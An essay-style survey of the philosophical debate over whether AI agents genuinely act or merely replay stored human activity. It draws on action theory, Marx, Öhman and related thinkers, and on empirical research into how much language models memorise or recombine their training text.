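# Whether AI systems can act or only replay past human action

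## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence systems now answer letters, change computer code and run errands on the internet with little supervision. People describe this in the language of action, saying that the system "decided" or "refused". One line of thought in philosophy and social theory holds that this language identifies the wrong doer, because whatever an AI system does is an after-effect of things people did earlier. People wrote the text it learned from, designed it and scored its practice attempts, and on this view the system replays that stored activity without itself acting. The dispute over this view draws on the philosophy of action, political theory, and what engineers know about how the systems come to behave as they do.

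An invented example shows what is in dispute. The owner of a small online seed shop goes to bed and leaves an AI agent running with a single instruction to keep the website up until morning. (In the industry, an AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools, memory and a standing task.) During the night, the checkout page begins to fail. The agent reads the error log and restarts the server, but the fault comes back. It traces the fault to free postage-calculation software that another group maintains and had updated that evening. The agent restores the older version, and the shop takes orders again. It then writes to the maintainer, describing the fault and suggesting a correction. Nobody asked it to do this, and the owner's instruction doesn't mention other people's software. The owner learns of the message at breakfast, when a thank-you arrives.

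Who wrote to the maintainer? The obvious answer is the agent. One could also say that the company behind it did, by training it to behave like this, or that the owner did, by setting it to work. A stranger answer, which has serious defenders, is that millions of people did, because the system learned from their writing what people do when they find a fault in someone else's program. Or perhaps nobody did, and the letter just happened, like a flood.

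Saying that an AI system does things does not settle whether it can act. Wong observes in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) that sceptics can treat all such talk as a manner of speaking, like saying that a volcano destroyed a village or a scarecrow frightened birds. Wong also complains that AI researchers mostly assume, without argument, that their systems are agents.

### Behaviour, action, agency and initiative

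Behaviour is anything a system does that an observer could record, including both the letter and the warmth coming off the server. Action is narrower, covering only behaviour that is properly the doer's own deed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry contrasts a fire burning a log with a cat stalking a bird (the cat acts in a sense in which the fire does not), and distinguishes both from what people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater. Ludwig Wittgenstein posed the classic question about the difference when he asked what remains if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. Wong gives a laboratory version, comparing a hand that someone raises in greeting with a hand that rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain. Theories differ on what the greeting has that the twitch lacks. According to the most widely held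 one, the causal theory of action, the greeting is an action because beliefs, desires and intentions cause the movement in the right way.

What a person does can also include the effects of their action, which philosophers call the accordion effect. Someone who flips a switch thereby turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, and has done all three. This makes "the owner wrote to the maintainer" less absurd than it sounds, since the owner pressed start and the letter followed. A good part of the difficulty is whether what the owner did still includes writing the letter when the system in between may itself be acting.

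Agency is the capacity to act. Wong separates two questions that the word "agency" tends to blur: whether a given stretch of behaviour is an action, and whether the system is an agent at all. Philosophers have mostly worked on the first question because they had healthy adult humans in mind, and nobody doubts that those are agents. We cannot assume the same of a machine. We can easily distinguish the seed-shop agent sending a letter from a disk failure garbling its files, which looks like something that merely happens to the system. But, as Wong notes of a similar contrast, being able to make this distinction within a machine does not yet show that the machine is active in any substantial sense.

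The AI field uses the word "agent" far more freely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reproduces the definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which counts as an agent anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat would meet that definition. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as software that can make plans to fit the context in environments that are not fully predictable, but calls it questionable whether such software has agency at all. Calling a product an "agent" therefore doesn't settle whether it can act. The legal sense of "agent", someone who acts on behalf of another, doesn't settle this either. But an attorney who acts for a client is still acting, which at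 least shows that working to somebody else's purposes does not rule out acting.

Initiative is starting a course of behaviour, or setting its aim, without instructions to do that particular thing. It is close to what Mitchell and colleagues call proactivity, the amount of goal-directed behaviour a system can take without direct specification from a user. The records of the night show that the seed-shop agent had initiative in this sense, because they contain a letter that the owner's instruction did not ask for. Philosophers who speak of an agent *initiating* an action usually require more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry reports wide agreement that agency involves initiation by the agent, but controversy over what initiation consists in. As an exception to that agreement, the encyclopedia's *Notes to Agency* cite Kieran Setiya's argument that guiding one's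 behaviour, without having initiated it, can be enough for agency. Whether the letter originated with the agent in the philosophers' sense remains open.

### How a current system is made and run

Developers begin with a model, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. The developers collect text, most of it by human authors, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training program repeatedly feeds the model a stretch of this text, and the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The program compares those probabilities with the token the author wrote, then shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Öhman (2025), in *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, uses leaked figures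 for OpenAI's GPT-4 to estimate that one person would need close to 100,000 years of uninterrupted reading to get through its training text.

This is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce recorded behaviour. Another example is a driving system that learns to match a human driver's steering. Developers usually follow it with a smaller round of imitation learning on sample conversations that show how an assistant should answer. Training produces a set of weights, not a file of these texts that the model can look things up in. The weights give the model an enormous number of dispositions, or standing tendencies to follow one kind of text with another.

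"Human text" needs a qualification, though, because a model may learn partly from the output of earlier models, which learned from people. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes companies approaching the limit of good human writing and beginning to add model-generated text, and predicts that such synthetic data will make up a growing share of training sets.

Reinforcement learning works from scores instead of records. Suppose the exercise is to repair a faulty program. The model makes several attempts, an automatic test marks each one as working or broken, and the training program adjusts the weights to make behaviour like that in the successful attempts more likely. Where no automatic test exists, people rate the results, or a second model trained on people's ratings does. The model can find a successful repair even if nobody has written one down before, though people did choose the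 exercise and the test. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability come increasingly from "post-training", which covers both the sample conversations and the scored practice.

A model by itself turns text into more text and then stops. To turn it into an agent, developers write an ordinary program around it, called scaffolding. For the seed shop, the program gives the model a text that contains the standing task, a list of available tools and notes from earlier steps. The model might output a request, in a fixed format, to open the error log. The program opens the log, adds the contents to the text and runs the model again, then repeats this loop with each new request. The letter to the maintainer would be one such request among perhaps dozens, a call to the email tool with an address and a message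 filled in. Someone had given the agent the email tool, but no one had told it to write to the maintainer.

Mitchell and colleagues grade systems by how much of this process the model's output controls. At the lowest level, a program only prints what the model produces. In a "multi-step agent", which is what the seed shop has, the system chooses which tools to use, when and how, from a set that people have determined. At the highest level, the system writes and runs new code.

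During the night the weights normally stay as training left them, so the agent has the same dispositions at three o'clock as it had at eleven. The text in front of the model does change, and by three o'clock it includes an error log that did not exist when training ended. The model outputs only probabilities for the next token. The program usually picks the token by a weighted random draw, so a rerun of the same night might have produced no letter.

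### The replay argument

The view that an AI system only replays stored human activity has several versions, and its proponents seldom set it out in steps. The replay argument below is a reconstruction of it.

1. The storage premise: what humans did earlier put the system's dispositions there.
2. The replay premise: what the system does now only exercises those dispositions and adds nothing of its own.
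3. The beginning premise: to act is to begin something now that is not merely the working out of what others did.

Therefore the system does not act.

The conclusion follows if "only" in the replay premise is read strictly. Suppose that training gave the seed-shop agent its tendency to report faults, but the letter also contained something no human had put in, such as a diagnosis of a fault only a few hours old. Then the storage premise would be true but the replay premise false, and the argument would fail. The storage premise is mostly a factual claim about training. The beginning premise is a philosophical claim, and its best-known source is the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that action brings something new into the world. The replay premise is both factual and philosophical, because "replay" can mean quite different things.

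"Replay" can mean verbatim copying, in which case the letter repeats a fault report from the training text. Anyone with access to that text could check this. It can also mean recombining. The model takes the courteous opening and the habit of listing the steps that reproduce a fault from thousands of old reports, and applies them to a fault that none of those reports describes. This is harder to check, partly because nobody has said how small the pieces can get before every sentence in the language counts as recombined. Or "replay" may refer only to where the model's dispositions come from. The letter might then resemble nothing anyone ever wrote, but the tendency to write such letters would still come from programmers whose habits the text recorded and developers whose scoring favoured it.

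Any system that people train almost certainly has inherited dispositions. But inheritance only concerns where the dispositions came from, and it takes a further argument to conclude that the system "adds nothing of its own". Copying would support that premise more strongly, though less than one might think, since a clerk who copies out a form letter and posts it has still done something. Someone who confuses inheritance with copying might show that an agent's dispositions came from elsewhere and then argue as if the agent had copied.

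### Whose agency, and whether it needs a mind

Writers also draw two conclusions from this material that readers often confuse. One is that the machine has no agency. Ohly (2024), in *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, holds that AI cannot act because anything it generates that seems new is an immediate effect of its training data and program. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches the same conclusion on similar grounds, arguing that the outputs come from probabilistic mappings learned from data, that their apparent meaning derives from people, and that a random draw among tokens is not a choice. The other conclusion is that agency is at work, and that it belongs to human beings. Öhman calls the agency of generative AI the agency of the past, and Vallor, in *Artificial Intelligence and Humanity’s Future*, calls it our own agency in altered form.

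Both camps deny that the machine has agency of its own, but they disagree about whether anyone was acting in the seed shop after two in the morning. If the machine has no agency and supplies none, nobody wrote the letter at that hour, though the owner or the company may still be responsible for it. If the agency belongs to past humans, a crowd of programmers who had never heard of the shop wrote it, and we then need to explain how people can act while they are asleep or dead. Evidence about training data might support either view.

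Wong argues that even if digital agency is parasitic on human agency and could not exist without it, artificial agents could still act. Timaite and Castelle, of the University of Warwick, challenge the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. If they are right, the answer to "who wrote to the maintainer?" may not be a single person or system.

Whether machines are conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be one, is a separate question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel characterise AI agency without requiring humanlike mental states; their example is a robot that crosses a room without humanlike beliefs about it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise adopts a functional notion of agency, based on how a system adapts its behaviour to outcomes rather than on experience. Some theories do tie agency to consciousness. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical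 Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) includes a moment of conscious decision among the things that agency implies, and Hornsby (1998), in *Agents’ experience and knowledge*, urges philosophers of action to remember that agents are conscious subjects. If agency requires conscious decision, proof that the seed-shop agent experiences nothing would show that it does not act. The replay argument does not need that proof, because none of its premises concerns experience. They would apply equally to a conscious machine whose dispositions all came from other people and which added nothing to them.

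## The argument that machines carry stored human action

The idea that machines store people's past activity is much older than machine learning. In *The Fragment on Machines*, part of his notebooks from 1858, Karl Marx wrote that when a worker uses a hand tool, the product depends on the worker's skill. In a mechanised factory, the machine "is itself the virtuoso", and the worker watches over it and guards against interruptions. Marx called the past labour in the machine objectified labour, meaning labour that has taken the form of a thing, and contrasted it with the living labour that somebody is performing now. In *Capital* he also called it dead labour. A commentary on MR Online likens his factory passages, in which dead labour comes alive to torment the living, to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*.

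### Labour, gestures and errands

Marx thought that machines hold both labour time and skill, and that the two behave differently. Labour time belongs to his theory of value. Marx's *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* count the past labour contained in machinery as part of the value of each commodity. Suppose that builders spend 1,000 hours on a loom, which wears out after weaving the cloth for 10,000 shirts. Each shirt then carries six minutes of the builders' labour, the most the loom can pass on. Marx thought the economist Lauderdale was absurd to treat machinery as a source of value in its own right. This is the closest Marx comes to the replay premise, since the loom passes on the value people put into it and adds none. But this is a claim about value, and a loom that adds no value still weaves. Marx himself writes of "the machine's action" on the raw material.

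The skill built into a loom isn't used up as the loom wears out, and a second workshop can build from the same drawings without taking anything from the first. Marx held that "the general productive forces of the social brain" enter machinery in this way and then look like a property of capital. The worker meets other people's science "as the power of the machine itself". In later versions of the storage premise, too, a power that seems to be the machine's belongs to people who are out of sight.

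In the notebooks, Marx explains how skill gets into machines mostly by pointing to science. Pasquinelli (2026), in *Machine, organism and language*, finds another explanation in *Capital*, and before it in Adam Smith and Charles Babbage. Workers divide a job into routine steps, and the machine's designer imitates that division. He calls this the labour theory of automation. Babbage followed it with the Difference Engine, his mechanical calculator, because a machine can be built to carry out a calculation only after somebody has broken the calculation into steps. On this account, the machine stores the way people organised the work among themselves more than it stores anybody's movements.

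Pasquinelli extends the idea to AI, which in his view automates relations that have settled into human cooperation, the division of labour and culture at large. One can draw the division of labour in a workshop and check a machine against the drawing, but culture at large is so broad that it is hard to think of anything an AI system could do that would not count as automating some relation found in it. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) similarly defines AI as any arrangement that outsources some part of human cognitive labour to machines. But "outsources" is an odd word to choose if the machine does nothing, because when a firm outsources work, somebody else does it.

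The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon argued in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958) that machines contain human gestures, knowledge and invention, crystallised into a working structure. He thought people miss this because they see machines either as neutral tools or as quasi-human rivals. A machine can carry a gesture in this sense without repeating the movement. Someone who sews by hand passes the whole needle through the cloth and back, whereas a sewing machine's needle has its eye near the point and never goes all the way through. The machine preserves the purpose of the old gesture and an inventor's way of achieving it.

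Simondon also thought that living things can change the terms of a problem they face, whereas machines cannot reshape their own forms to solve one. In *Technics and Text*, de Freitas quotes his remark that "for the machine, there are no problems, only data that modulate the transducers" (a transducer turns one kind of signal or energy into another). De Freitas recounts that in the same year, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt launched the perceptron, a five-ton computer that learned to tell punch cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right by correcting its own errors. Simondon could have answered that the problem was Rosenblatt's and that the machine only ever had data. But a machine that alters its own settings after mistakes does more than store a human gesture unchanged.

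In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), the sociologist Bruno Latour describes how people delegate tasks to objects. A town that wants drivers to slow down outside a school can post a police officer there or install a speed bump, also known as a sleeping policeman. The bump takes over the officer's job without reproducing any of the officer's gestures, and it can't let an ambulance through. Drivers also slow down for a different reason, to spare their car's suspension rather than out of respect for the law. Latour's account fits the replay argument poorly, however, because he counts the bump among the actors in the scene.

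In *Art and Agency* (1998), the anthropologist Alfred Gell ranks agents more carefully. He distinguishes primary agents, who have intentions, from secondary agents, which are the dolls, idols, cars and weapons through which people affect places where they are not present. One of his examples is the landmines that Pol Pot's soldiers laid in Cambodia. Gell counts the mines as part of what makes the soldier the agent he is, because they let him kill people in places he left long ago. The mine carries the soldier's intention to kill whoever steps on it, so the death is his doing whenever it happens, even if he is asleep or dead by then.

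A trained model fits this scheme badly. For example, the seed-shop agent's training text included a fault report that a programmer posted in 2014 to get one bug fixed. He had no intention concerning a seed shop or its postage software, so there was none for the model to carry.

### Actions that keep the same shape

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch argue that machines can reproduce only "mimeomorphic" actions, which people perform, or would be content to perform, with the same movements each time. Dialling a telephone number is one example. Someone who copied the finger movements exactly would get the call through even without knowing what a telephone was.

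People, by contrast, can greet each other by nodding, waving, saying good morning or asking after a sick child. Someone who used the same words and the same smile every time, at weddings and at funerals, would soon stop counting as greeting anybody. Collins and Kusch call actions like greeting polimorphic (spelled with an *i*, as in *polis*) because choosing a suitable behaviour requires understanding the society one is in.

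By this test, the agent should not have been able to write the letter to the maintainer. Writing to a stranger about a fault in their software, without sounding rude or helpless, is among the most polimorphic tasks in office work. A defender of the theory can say that the agent only produced text and that the maintainer, a charitable reader, supplied the rest. Collins has long argued that people correct defects in machine output without noticing. This objection has some force, but the theory's own criterion was whether behaviour varies suitably with circumstances, and the letter met it by describing that night's fault to the person who could repair it.

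A better defence is that Collins and Kusch were right about machines that store *movements*, but that training stores something else, namely how people's wording varied with their circumstances across an enormous number of cases. The theory would then still apply to looms and telephone diallers, but not to language models. This defence also uses "stored" in a looser sense, because nobody decided which habits of which programmers would end up in the weights, the way an engineer decides the shape of every cam in a loom.

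### Öhman's route from traces to agency

Carl Öhman, a political scientist at Uppsala University, offers an account of this kind of store. In *We are Building Gods* (2024), he argues that large language models are gods in the anthropological sense. Such a god is the personified authority of a group through time, which lets a whole collective of ancestors speak with one voice. He sets out the steps of the argument in a 2025 article.

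Öhman begins by defining a datum as a difference, in the smallest case the difference between 0 and 1. A difference has to exist in some material as a mark, and a mark is a trace of something that happened. He concludes that data not only describe the past but are what is left of it, as a corpse is what is left of a person. He considers the objection that a great deal of data is false. If someone writes down that a thing happened yesterday when it didn't, the note is not a remnant of yesterday's events, but it is a remnant of the writing, or a crystallisation of it, a term he borrows from Marxist language.

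This answer supports the storage premise, because writing is something people do, but the definition covers much more than human action. Öhman's examples of data include the records of an electric meter, which are traces of a current. Another of his examples, a program that finds tumours in X-rays, may have learned both from radiologists' verdicts, which are human acts, and from pictures of bodies, which mostly are not. Öhman moves from "the past" to "our past voices", but the two are the same only for systems that learned from what people said and wrote.

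The next step is training, which Öhman describes as refinement. He compares it mainly to oil production. Marine organisms sink to the sea floor and turn into crude oil under pressure, a refinery separates petrol from the oil, and an engine burns the petrol to move a car. Öhman finds no single moment in this sequence when the organisms cease to exist. Likewise, training gradually turns billions of small acts of writing into something that can hold a conversation. He argues that such a product may look nothing like its raw material and still consist of it, just as someone who eats a pancake is eating eggs, milk, flour and butter. He also cites Latour, who followed researchers in the Amazon as they reduced a stretch of jungle, stage by stage, to a diagram in a report. Öhman considers the diagram a very small, portable piece of the jungle.

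Unlike petrol and diagrams, AI systems answer questions, so Öhman still has to explain their agency. He turns to Émile Durkheim's theory of totems, in which a clan worships an animal or a plant and feels a great power in it. According to Durkheim, the power is the clan's own, because the members have invested their trust and loyalty in the object and feel them return as a single force. Some early anthropologists added that dead ancestors gradually lose their separate identities and merge into gods. In Öhman's version, data take the place of the clan's devotion, and users mistake the human past for a force from outside humanity.

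Since a trained model looks nothing up, Öhman compares it to muscle memory, in which practice changes the body without leaving a memory of any particular session. He also compares it to a person with permanent amnesia who can answer questions about the past but cannot remember it.

Öhman thus accepts the storage premise, at least for systems that learn from large bodies of data, and something close to the replay premise. But he attributes the behaviour to the past rather than concluding that it is nobody's action.

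Öhman also comes close to the beginning premise when he discusses courts. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared judges to novelists writing a chain novel in turn, each of whom must fit a new chapter to the existing ones. Living judges, Öhman writes, make "genuine decisions that are not merely products of the past". If they came to rely on AI for their verdicts, past generations would be interpreting their own laws and rulings. He calls this a tyranny of the past, and thinks it would be bad even if earlier generations had been saints and the machine were unbiased, because it would upset the balance of power between the dead and the living.

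The weak point is why a model could not be one more author in the chain. Öhman says that the machine makes no subjective assessments, its biases aside. But a model that applies an old precedent to a dispute nobody foresaw also has to decide, in some sense of "decide", which features of the precedent matter. Whether it contributes anything in doing so is just what the replay premise denies, and Öhman asserts the denial without arguing for it. (Living judges were formed by statutes, teachers and precedents as well, which makes trouble for the contrast from the other side.)

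He is extending these ideas into a book. Uppsala University's article about the project, *We buy a sense of security from machines*, gives the planned title as "Gods of data" and describes a thought experiment from the book. A young couple who have begun to quarrel ask an AI relationship coach whether they should stay together. The coach has their DNA, their childhood photographs and everything they have ever written. It tells them that there is a 98 per cent probability of disaster and that it has already found them better partners. Öhman stipulates that the coach is right, but argues that by obeying it the couple would lose their courage and their faith in each other, since love always involves risk.

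Many readers will share the unease, but it doesn't show that the coach *is* the past. The couple would give up just as much by obeying an infallible oracle that had learned nothing from humans. Someone could therefore accept Öhman's warning about handing over decisions without accepting his thesis about whose agency people are handing them to.

### Why origin is not identity

A car's motion comes from energy stored by dead plankton, but the plankton are not driving the car, and its motion is not their swimming. Öhman is right that no single moment separates the organisms from the fuel, but gradual change is still change, just as a child becomes an adult without any single day separating the two. If an unbroken chain were enough for identity, there would be no reason to stop at the plankton, and the car's motion would also be ancient sunlight, because the plankton got their energy from the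 sun. Likewise, the people who wrote the training text picked up their phrases from other people, who had picked them up from others.

In one respect, Öhman's case is stronger than the oil comparison suggests. Training passes on patterns in what people did, whereas petrol passes on only energy, and the plankton's behaviour has no effect on how a car drives. If programmers had routinely insulted each other in fault reports, the seed-shop agent's letter would probably have been ruder. This dependence is the best evidence for the storage premise.

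The pancake comparison seems better because the ingredients do affect the taste, but training doesn't use up text the way a cook uses up eggs. The weights also don't contain the text as a pancake contains egg, except where a model has memorised passages, which researchers can measure. The text shaped the weights. Öhman describes this as being "constituted by the past", but "shaped by the past" would be more accurate and much less startling.

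Öhman thinks an act can shape a later event so thoroughly that the event counts as the same act continuing. His example is a phone call from your mother, in which the voice you hear is hers and not the phone's imitation of it. That is true, but the voice is hers because she is speaking now, and if she changes her mind in the middle of a sentence, the words you hear change too. An old answering-machine message is hers in a weaker sense, because she did once say those words. If someone trains a program on her recordings and has it read out a sentence she never spoke, the result has her timbre and perhaps her turns of phrase, but she hasn't said anything, and she would be entitled to object if anyone claimed she had. A language model that writes a new letter is much more like this imitation than the phone call.

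An act can extend past the death of the person who performs it. A woman who leaves her house to her niece gives it to her, even though the niece gets the keys after her aunt dies. Under the accordion effect, the aunt's act includes the transfer because the transfer carries out her decision about that house and that niece. None of the programmers whose work is in the training text made a decision that the letter to the maintainer carries out, although they helped make the letter possible, as the inventors of email did.

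Öhman's talk of gods suggests the most interesting version of the argument, in which all the programmers together wrote the letter, though no single one of them did. But the people whose words fill a training set were never a group. They lived in different countries and decades, most of them had never heard of each other, and they disagreed about nearly everything. Öhman says that training moulds their traces into a *unified* agency, but then the unity dates from the training. Before that there was only text, and no agent for the later behaviour to belong to, so it seems more natural to say that training made something new out of the past than that the past has resumed acting.

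The comparison with a totem doesn't help here because, on Durkheim's theory, a totem has power only as long as the clan believes in it. If the clan lost its faith, the totem would be only a carving. The seed-shop letter went out at night, while the owner was asleep and nobody was believing anything about the agent.

### What Öhman leaves out

Öhman acknowledges several limits to his argument, mostly in notes. It concerns systems that learn from large amounts of existing data. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning or rule-based systems, in which programmers write the instructions by hand. He names AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, as a machine-learning system that the argument doesn't fit. The claim in his title, "Wherever there is AI there is memory", is therefore broader than his argument.

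Öhman leaves out rule-based systems, which have the least to do with data in his sense. But they fit the older accounts best, because a particular person wrote each rule and wanted the machine to follow it, much as a town council wants cars to slow down at a bump. So the storage premise can be true of them even though Öhman's version of it doesn't apply. Leaving out reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for his argument. He does include learning from people's ratings in the refinement process, on the ground that ratings are another type of data. But an agent like the one in the seed shop may also have trained on exercises scored by an automatic test, and his account doesn't cover that part of its training.

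He also leaves open whether synthetic data are traces of the past. By his definition they must be traces of something, but a page of model output most directly records a run of a computer program. To count it as a remnant of human action, we have to assume that data remain traces of human action after a second round of refinement, and then a third. That is a lot to assume, given how many problems the first round raises.

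Öhman's last concession matters most. He admits that if something of the past is present, it can no longer be in the past, and he leaves it to the philosophy of time to explain how the past could extend into the present. One easy explanation is that the *results* of the past are present, as they always are, and that some of them are very elaborate. Nobody would dispute that, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the past itself is acting.

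Research on human memory supports the same conclusion. In *AI and memory*, Hoskins (2024) reports the finding that a memory is less a stored trace than a reconstruction, strongly influenced by the situation in which the person recalls it. If even remembering depends so heavily on the present, then a letter that a program writes about an error log a few hours old should depend on it at least as much.

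### Storage without an agent in the store

One can accept that machines store human action and still deny that the past is doing anything. Shannon Vallor's comparison of AI to a mirror, in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), comes close to this view. According to Öhman, she insists that the body we see in a mirror is not a body. He answers that the reflection is the real thing in reduced form. Vallor's position is stronger, since a reflection has no pulse. But a mirror is a poor comparison for storage, because it keeps nothing and shows whoever is in front of it now.

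In her essay on AI and humanity's future, Vallor uses the metaphor of ghosts instead, which fits better because ghosts come from the past. When a facial recognition system fails on black faces, she writes, no machine has formed a racist intention, and people are meeting their own old injustice, reanimated in software. This is a convincing account of where such failures come from. She also claims that even a surprising new behaviour remains ours, partly because humans classify it as an achievement and not as an error. That doesn't follow, since judges at a diving competition decide which dives are good without performing them.

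*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) goes further in denying that the model is an agent. It groups large models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really in a relationship with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. The paper treats the agent on the screen as a storytelling device, a successor to Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

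Farrell and colleagues agree with Öhman about where the material comes from but disagree about what it does. They think the person at the keyboard is the one acting, and that the earlier applicants aren't acting now, any more than the author of a library book acts when somebody borrows it. Real agents, they say, perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do this some day, but in March 2025 they judged all existing systems to be very far from it.

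A library catalogue is a good comparison for a model that answers a question, but less so for the seed-shop agent, which looked for another cause when its first repair failed. The agent acted on a changing world and revised its view of it, at least to a modest degree, which a catalogue does not do. Farrell and colleagues' strongest remaining point is about goals, because the owner supplied the agent's standing task.

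Five months later Farrell, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, set out several ways of developing the view. One of them challenges Öhman's theological account by drawing on the anthropologist Scott Atran, who explains belief in gods partly by a mental mechanism for detecting predators and other agents. The mechanism is so easily triggered that people see faces in clouds and intentions in computers. Öhman holds that people who worship AI are responding to a real agency, which belongs to their ancestors. If Atran is right, there may be no agency there, and the worshippers' detection mechanism has misfired. Both accounts explain why a chatbot *seems* to be somebody, but neither settles whether a system acts, because a mechanism that often misfires can also be right.

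Farrell also describes the approach of Leif Weatherby, who draws on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure in *Language Machines* to argue that language models capture language as a cultural system. Such a system exists only because people speak and write, but it is not itself something anybody did. For example, the English convention that "kind regards" belongs at the end of a letter is not an action anyone performed. If training extracts regularities like this one, "stored human action" is a loose description even of models trained only on human text, because what they store is closer to a set of customs.

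Farrell and colleagues compare a model's output to a market price, which compresses the choices of countless buyers and sellers into one figure. They write that such summaries "both depend on and go beyond" what individual people know and decide. The price comes entirely from human choices, but no trader decided on it, and it may reflect a shortage that no single trader knew about. If the same holds for a language model, the replay premise could be false even if every one of the model's dispositions came from people, because combining what people put in can produce something that none of them put there.

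## How far a model's output copies or recombines what people made

Farrell and colleagues' comparison with market prices suggests that a model's output can contain something no individual put there, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Several groups have tried to find out by comparing outputs with training data, mostly for systems that learn by imitation. Knowing how imitation learning changes a model's weights makes their results easier to follow.

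### What the training program minimises

The training program adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as it can:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the tokens of the training text in order, and $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights. The expression $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to the token the author actually wrote at position $t$, given the tokens before it. The logarithm, with the minus sign in front, turns this probability into a cost in bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a token at 1/1,024 costs ten, and a token at probability 1 costs nothing. The sum adds up these costs, and dividing by $N$ gives the average cost per token, which engineers call the loss. (They usually take natural logarithms, which only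 changes the unit.)

A model can reduce its training loss by memorising particular details or by learning patterns that many texts share. If the training text includes a fault report from 2014 that mentions order number 48213, storing that number in the weights lowers the loss on that one report. If the weights instead capture a habit common to thousands of reports, such as giving the version number right after the name of the software, the loss on all those reports falls a little. Equal reductions count equally towards the total loss, so minimising it favours both memorising and generalising.

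A model with unlimited capacity would minimise its training loss by memorising the training text. An opening that occurs only once in that text has only one recorded continuation, and the loss is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 1. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would therefore recite the rest of the passage when given such an opening. But the loss is calculated only on the training text, so it doesn't determine how the model should continue other text, such as the seed-shop agent's error log. That continuation depends on whatever regularities training has left in the weights.

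### How much text the weights can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models can memorise by training them on random text, which has no patterns to generalise from. They built sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information (2^11 = 2,048) and doesn't help predict the next, so a model can get its average loss below 11 bits per token only by memorising sequences. They trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of sequences. The amount memorised rose to about 3.6 bits per weight, then stopped rising however many sequences they added.

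Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on web text with duplicates removed. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and began to predict unseen text better. One theory they offer is that a full model can save more bits only by storing what many passages have in common. When trained on the largest datasets, the models completed training passages word for word about as often as passages that weren't in their training data. Some sentences are predictable, so a verbatim match is weaker evidence of copying than it seems.

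These numbers put a rough limit on copying in larger models. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion weights and learned from about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that text. The comparison is crude, because text compresses well and the random-token experiments stopped at 20 million weights. The figure also varies between models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on another family of models, which stored only about 0.78 bits per weight. Both figures measure what the models stored, so their true capacity could be higher, but it would have to be far higher for a model to keep most of its training text.

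An average can hide wide variation in how much models copy. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, found that some commercial models could reproduce large parts of a famous book almost word for word, although most tests recovered a tenth of a book or less. A model that prints a chapter of a novel is replaying what the novelist wrote. Counting only exact copies also misses some cases. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a passage with a measured probability of zero of being reproduced exactly, but an 86 per cent probability of being reproduced with at most five small edits. Larger models showed more copying of both kinds.

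### Tracing an output to its sources

Finding where the wording of an ordinary answer occurs in a model's training data requires access to all of that data, which most companies keep private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches it. For one of these models, the tool compares each response with 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens and, within about five seconds, highlights the parts of the response that occur there word for word.

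In one example, the model wrote a Tolkien-style story that included the sentence "I'm going on an adventure", which the tool found in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In another, the model solved a competition math problem, and the tool found one step of the solution in the training data, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things out of ten. The hobbit sentence may well be borrowed. But anyone who does the calculation gets 210 and writes it in much the same notation, so that match doesn't show whether the model copied the step or computed it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output.

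The tool selects only the longest and most unusual matches, so the highlighting doesn't measure the share of copied text. For a response of 450 tokens it starts with 23 matches, and that number rises in proportion to the length of the response. The tool can also miss copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when somebody renames the variables in a piece of code, exact matching works only on short stretches, because every new name interrupts the match.

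If someone ran the seed-shop agent's letter through such a tool, it would presumably highlight "thank you for maintaining this." It would not highlight the error message quoted in the letter, because the agent copied that word for word from that night's log. This is still copying, but the message recorded something that had happened an hour before, and no author of the training text wrote it.

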